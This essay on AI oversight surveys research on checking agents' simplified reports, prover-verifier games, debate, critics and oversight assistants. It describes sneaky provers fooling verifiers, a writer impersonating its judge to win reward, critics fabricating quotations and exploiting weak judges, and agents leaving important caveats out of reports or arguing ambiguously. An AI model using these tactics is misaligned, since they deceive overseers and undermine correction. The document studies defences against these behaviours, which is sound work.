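A company can have software compare each simplified report with its source before the overseer sees it. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Interpretable Model-Fingerprints* (2026) describes a tool that splits the original into units of meaning and tests each one against the simplified text, using a model trained to judge whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The tool gives one score for contradictions and a second that combines support with similarity of meaning, which is meant to be higher when the simplified text keeps the original content.

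An overseer needs the second kind of score, which measures what the text has kept, because a search for contradictions could miss a report's failure to mention that the rollback is untested. The second kind could flag that omission, but it might also flag a deleted footnote. Simpler methods that count shared words are a poor substitute. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports that, in a competition on rewriting biomedical abstracts, such scores generally agreed poorly with people's judgements of accuracy, even with four human-written versions of every sentence for comparison.

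Software can hand uncertain cases to a person. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes such a procedure for research results produced with AI. The author first writes down exactly what needs checking, including the conditions of the claim, and the AI system may not change this target without permission. A critical deviation halts the audit until a person decides what to do. The audit can also end with the verdict "undecided" rather than pass or fail, for instance because the claim is ambiguous.

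The same procedure includes a test that would suit simplified reports. The auditor changes one condition or item of data and runs the check again. If the result stays the same when it should have changed, the check was not using that item. For the database change, a tester could edit the full report to say that the rollback had passed its tests, then ask for a new plain version. If the new version matched the old one, the overseer could not tell from the plain report whether the rollback worked. The tester would not need a list of correct wordings, but would need to know which facts to change and to run the test several times, since a model's wording can vary by chance.

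How much such a system helps depends on how many omissions the software detects. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 plain reports lack an important caveat. If the software did as well as the more sensitive method that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes, it would send a reviewer about 93 reports, of which 37 lacked a caveat. The other 63 faulty reports would reach the overseer unflagged. Reading 93 reports is much less work than reading 1,000, but an overseer who assumed that unflagged reports had no important omissions could end up worse off than without the system. The reviewer must also be able to understand the full report, or they will be no better able than the overseer to judge what is missing.

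Belem and colleagues suggest generating several versions and letting a checker reject those that change the certainty. This alternative needs less human time, but they have not tested it.

### What the safeguards cost

Keeping every caveat makes an explanation longer. When August and colleagues had a model explain every detail of a paper, the result was twice as long as the original text and lost most of the gain in reading ease. The systematic review of medical displays likewise found that people generally understood displays better when they contained less information. An overseer might be unable to find the field that matters in a form with 30 fields, even if the form preserves everything.

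Long lists of warnings are easy to ignore, especially if they look the same each time. US rules require printed drug advertisements to summarise all the risks, but they do not require companies to highlight the severe ones, according to *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs* (Markell, Odouard and colleagues, 2024). One advertisement for aripiprazole listed akathisia among nausea, headache and dizziness, although 25 per cent of patients on the drug developed it in the trials, compared with 4 per cent on a placebo. The advertisement met the rules, but a reader could easily have taken akathisia for another minor complaint. Putting the most serious risks first in an agent's list would help, as would leaving out warnings that apply to every change.

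A form can also make everyone who uses it leave out whatever its designers didn't think of. Regulators prescribe what the official European documents on new cancer drugs contain, but Davis and colleagues found that patients can't use them to tell drugs with a meaningful benefit from those whose effects are very uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a higher dose of the dementia drug donepezil against the recommendation of its own medical and statistical reviewers. Schwartz and Woloshin note that doctors could not learn of the reviewers' objection from the label.

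A form for database changes could include an open question, such as "What else might make someone refuse this?" But this again relies on the agent's judgement, and works only if the agent is willing and able to answer well. Reviewing changes that went wrong would be a slower but more reliable way to improve the form. If a failure came from something the agent knew but the form had no field for, the company could add one. It could also remove a field that had never changed anyone's decision.

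## Can a second model, or training with a weaker checker, recover what was left out?

A form with an open question still relies on the agent to answer it well. Researchers have tried to reduce that reliance by training a strong model to write solutions that a weaker one can check, or by giving a second model an incentive to look for what the first left out.

### Training a writer against a weaker checker

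In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school maths problems with known answers, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

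The prover-verifier game is meant to prevent this. The prover is a strong model that writes solutions. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, that judges them. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier studies a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
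3. The researchers add the new solutions, including the successful tricks, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

A trick that works in one round tends to fail in the next. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution claimed that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The later solution's arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

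The version of the reward that worked best was

R = c × h × V′ if V′ is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem. A solution that scores no higher than average gets −1 even if it is correct.

To find out whether people benefited too, the researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as the original model's, although the trained prover solved many more problems. A pilot with ten people gave weaker evidence that later sneaky solutions were harder for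 people to catch. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Legible solutions were not necessarily shorter. For example, the original model immediately gave Shawna's age as 3², while the trained prover first stated Aliya's age and then worked through each multiplication.

The gain in legibility came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The helpful prover improved about half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report the original results as 60 per cent accuracy with the game and 80 per cent without it.

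### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn its solution into something people can check. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver for correctness, left it fixed, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer when in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer when in its sneaky role.

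| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy. The table may exaggerate its advantage, because the ordinary game did much worse here than in the original study. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be partly because their prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

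The translator's job resembles writing a plain report from a full one. Kim and Lee report 99.8 per cent faithfulness, but they measured only whether the translator's final answer matches the solver's. If a full report concludes that a database change works, a plain version that says it "works and is ready" would count as faithful even if it left out the warning about the rollback.

### A correct answer can still be an incomplete report

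A verifier of maths solutions is given the whole problem, and a gap in the solution matters only if the answer is wrong. But the warning about the untested rollback matters even if the change works, as it may well do. A grader that checked only whether the change worked would mark the report correct with or without the warning.

The reward could even discourage the prover from including the warning. If the verifier learned to associate doubt with wrong answers, it could score an honest report on a sound change below average for mentioning the rollback, and the prover would get a reward of −1.

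A game that trained models to keep caveats would need reports labelled by whether they include the important risks and conditions, and a sneaky role that leaves one out. The verifier would also need the full report or the log, because a verifier that sees only "works and is ready" can't tell that a test is missing. Neither paper tried this. Kirchner and colleagues' result is still encouraging, because solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check, even though the prover was never trained on people's judgements. It is not known whether the same would happen with caveats.

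### Giving a rival a reason to object

In a debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts, and each is rewarded if the judge sides with it. Critique is simpler, with one model answering and another looking for faults. If raters reward an agent for leaving out the untested rollback, a rival that can read the log has an equally strong incentive to mention it.

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw critiques written by a model.

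Debate has had mixed results, but some of the best came when the judge lacked information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe experiments in which the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, so it may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many errors people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An overseer who has only a plain report is in much the same position as the judges who could not read the passage.

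Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and several models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
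|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate improved people's accuracy, unlike advice from a single adviser, but people who had read a debate still scored not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Results for model judges varied, and the drop in Claude's accuracy could be due to chance. A company that replaces its human overseers with a weaker model can't assume that debate will help the model too.

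Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a model judge. Their judges could see the whole task, either a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and had to decide whether a stronger model's answer was right. A critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as they did without a critic. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the answer for itself much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that the critic would need to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and that the judge would need to check the critic's claims.

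In the earlier invented example, where 5 per cent of database changes are faulty and approving a faulty one causes a loss of 100, a fall of that size would reduce the average loss by about 0.4 to 0.5 per change. The benefit would disappear if the critic also led overseers to refuse an extra 4 to 5 per cent of sound changes.

Adding a critic won't necessarily make an agent disclose more. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) analyses senders who can conceal evidence but cannot lie. When disclosure is free, each sender reveals what it would have revealed alone. The paper assumes each sender has its own evidence, whereas an agent and its critic may read the same log. Still, the result is a reason to expect the benefit to come from what the critic reveals, at least until training changes how the agent writes.

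### What critics learn to say

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a writer and a critic together on harder maths problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six of those times, the writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Without a critic, the writer learned to fool the judge. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, the writer did not do this, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The writer's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it.

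The critic learned to point out steps the writer had skipped and claims it had not justified, which is close to what an overseer needs. But the writer still took shortcuts late in training, so having a critic did not teach it to include everything. The critic also learned to quibble over ambiguities in the problems. In some runs the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward came from rejections, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely fabricated quotations, and the judge was easily swayed.

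The critic also needed a word limit. In early experiments without one, it won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit its judge unless something restrains it.

Every plain report leaves something out, so a critic trained this way could always raise a true objection. The overseer would have to decide which omissions matter, and a weaker overseer may not be able to.

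### The database change under challenge

Suppose the agent reports that the database change "works and is ready", and a critic with access to the log and the approval rules raises four objections.

| Objection | Is it true? | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the rollback. | Yes | Refuse until someone tests it |
| No administrator has approved the change. | Yes | Refuse until one does |
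| Searches may be slow for an hour. | Yes | Approve if nothing else is wrong |
| Last night's backup failed. | No, the critic invented it | Ignore it |

The last objection is the easiest to answer. The critic could be required to support every claim about the log with a quotation from it, and ordinary software could check that the quotation is there. This would stop the critic from making things up, but not from quoting selectively.

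The slow searches are harder to handle because the objection about them is true. If the critic earns reward for every refusal, training can push it to exaggerate how serious an hour of slow searches is. One remedy is to require the critic to state what would happen if the overseer ignored the objection, and to let the agent reply. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no measurable difference in their experiments. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit with their ordinary judge, but replies did help their weakened judge, so they may be worth including when the overseer is weak.

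Another remedy is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using known answers. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to persuade the judge.

The agent could also try to evade the first objection with an ambiguous reply, such as "the change has passed its tests", which may be true of the change but not of the rollback. AISI describes early experiments in which dishonest debaters won with ambiguous language, and a proposed remedy called cross-examination. The critic questions a copy of the agent saved earlier, before the agent knew where the argument was going. Here the critic could ask whether "tests" includes a test of the rollback. If the copy says yes, the critic can use the log to disprove it, and if it says no, the overseer learns about the missing test.

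According to AISI, more recent debate experiments with people have not used cross-examination. AISI also says that testing it with people takes careful design, because nobody can fully reproduce a person's earlier state of mind. Developers can save and rerun a model, so cross-examination suits AI agents better than their human stand-ins. There is still little evidence of how much it helps.

### When nobody can find the flaw

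A critic can name a missing rollback test because the log lists the tests that ran. Some flaws are much harder to locate. Suppose the agent argues in 20 steps that the change cannot fail and so needs no rollback. The critic is sure that one step is wrong but can't tell which. An overseer who checks one step at random has a 95 per cent chance of picking a sound one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and AISI notes that it also appeared in the early experiments with people.

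*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the critic to win without finding the flaw. The agent, as prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The critic, as estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The agent must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the critic wins.

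In the example, the critic could give each step a 95 per cent chance of being sound. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 20 were sound would be only about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). The agent could do better by replacing the argument with evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a similar example in which a programmer has to supply enough tests to make the code credible, even if no single test is conclusive. For the database change, that would mean testing the rollback.

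The method favours caution because it also rejects some correct arguments. An argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not change the conclusion much. Someone with a sound but unstable argument for a change might therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest critic can win on average against a dishonest agent with comparable computational effort, even if the agent's argument is unstable.

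These results are theoretical, and AISI describes the protocol as untested and invites researchers to try it with people. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem. The protocol also deals only with claims the agent makes, so an omission would come up in the debate only if the agent had to defend a claim such as "the log contains no other reason to refuse", which is much broader than "the change works".

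### Assistants that search the full record

An overseer can also use an oversight assistant, a model that reads an agent's full record and answers the overseer's questions about it without taking a side. It can search thousands of pages of logs for a rollback test, and the overseer can keep asking until they understand the answer.

However, the assistant's answer is also a simplification and can leave out the same information as the agent's report. Fox and colleagues' model judges were poor at noticing that a fact was missing from medical notes, so asking the assistant "Is anything missing?" is probably unreliable. A specific question such as "Has anyone tested the rollback?" gives it something definite to look for, and a company could have it answer a fixed list of such questions for every change.

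The assistant should also say where it looked. If it searched only yesterday's log, "I found no rollback test in yesterday's log" is more accurate than "there was no rollback test", and much more accurate than "no problems found". Quoting the log would probably also help, since Wake and colleagues' model judge accepted far fewer false videos when given copied sentences than when given summaries.

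Overseers may not use an assistant's help well. AISI asks whether raters tend to ignore an assistant or follow it uncritically, and warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine. An overseer who has seen 200 correct answers from an assistant may stop opening the quotations. The company could test for this by occasionally including a practice case with an untested rollback, then recording whether the assistant mentions it and whether the overseer acts on it.

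A critic could check the assistant's summary. Kenton and colleagues say methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as summarising long records, including those of coding agents, but they tested only maths. A second model may also share the first one's blind spots. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. They suspect that similar models can easily predict each other's mistakes. If the agent left out the rollback because it looked like a technical detail, an assistant built on the same model might leave it out for the same reason.
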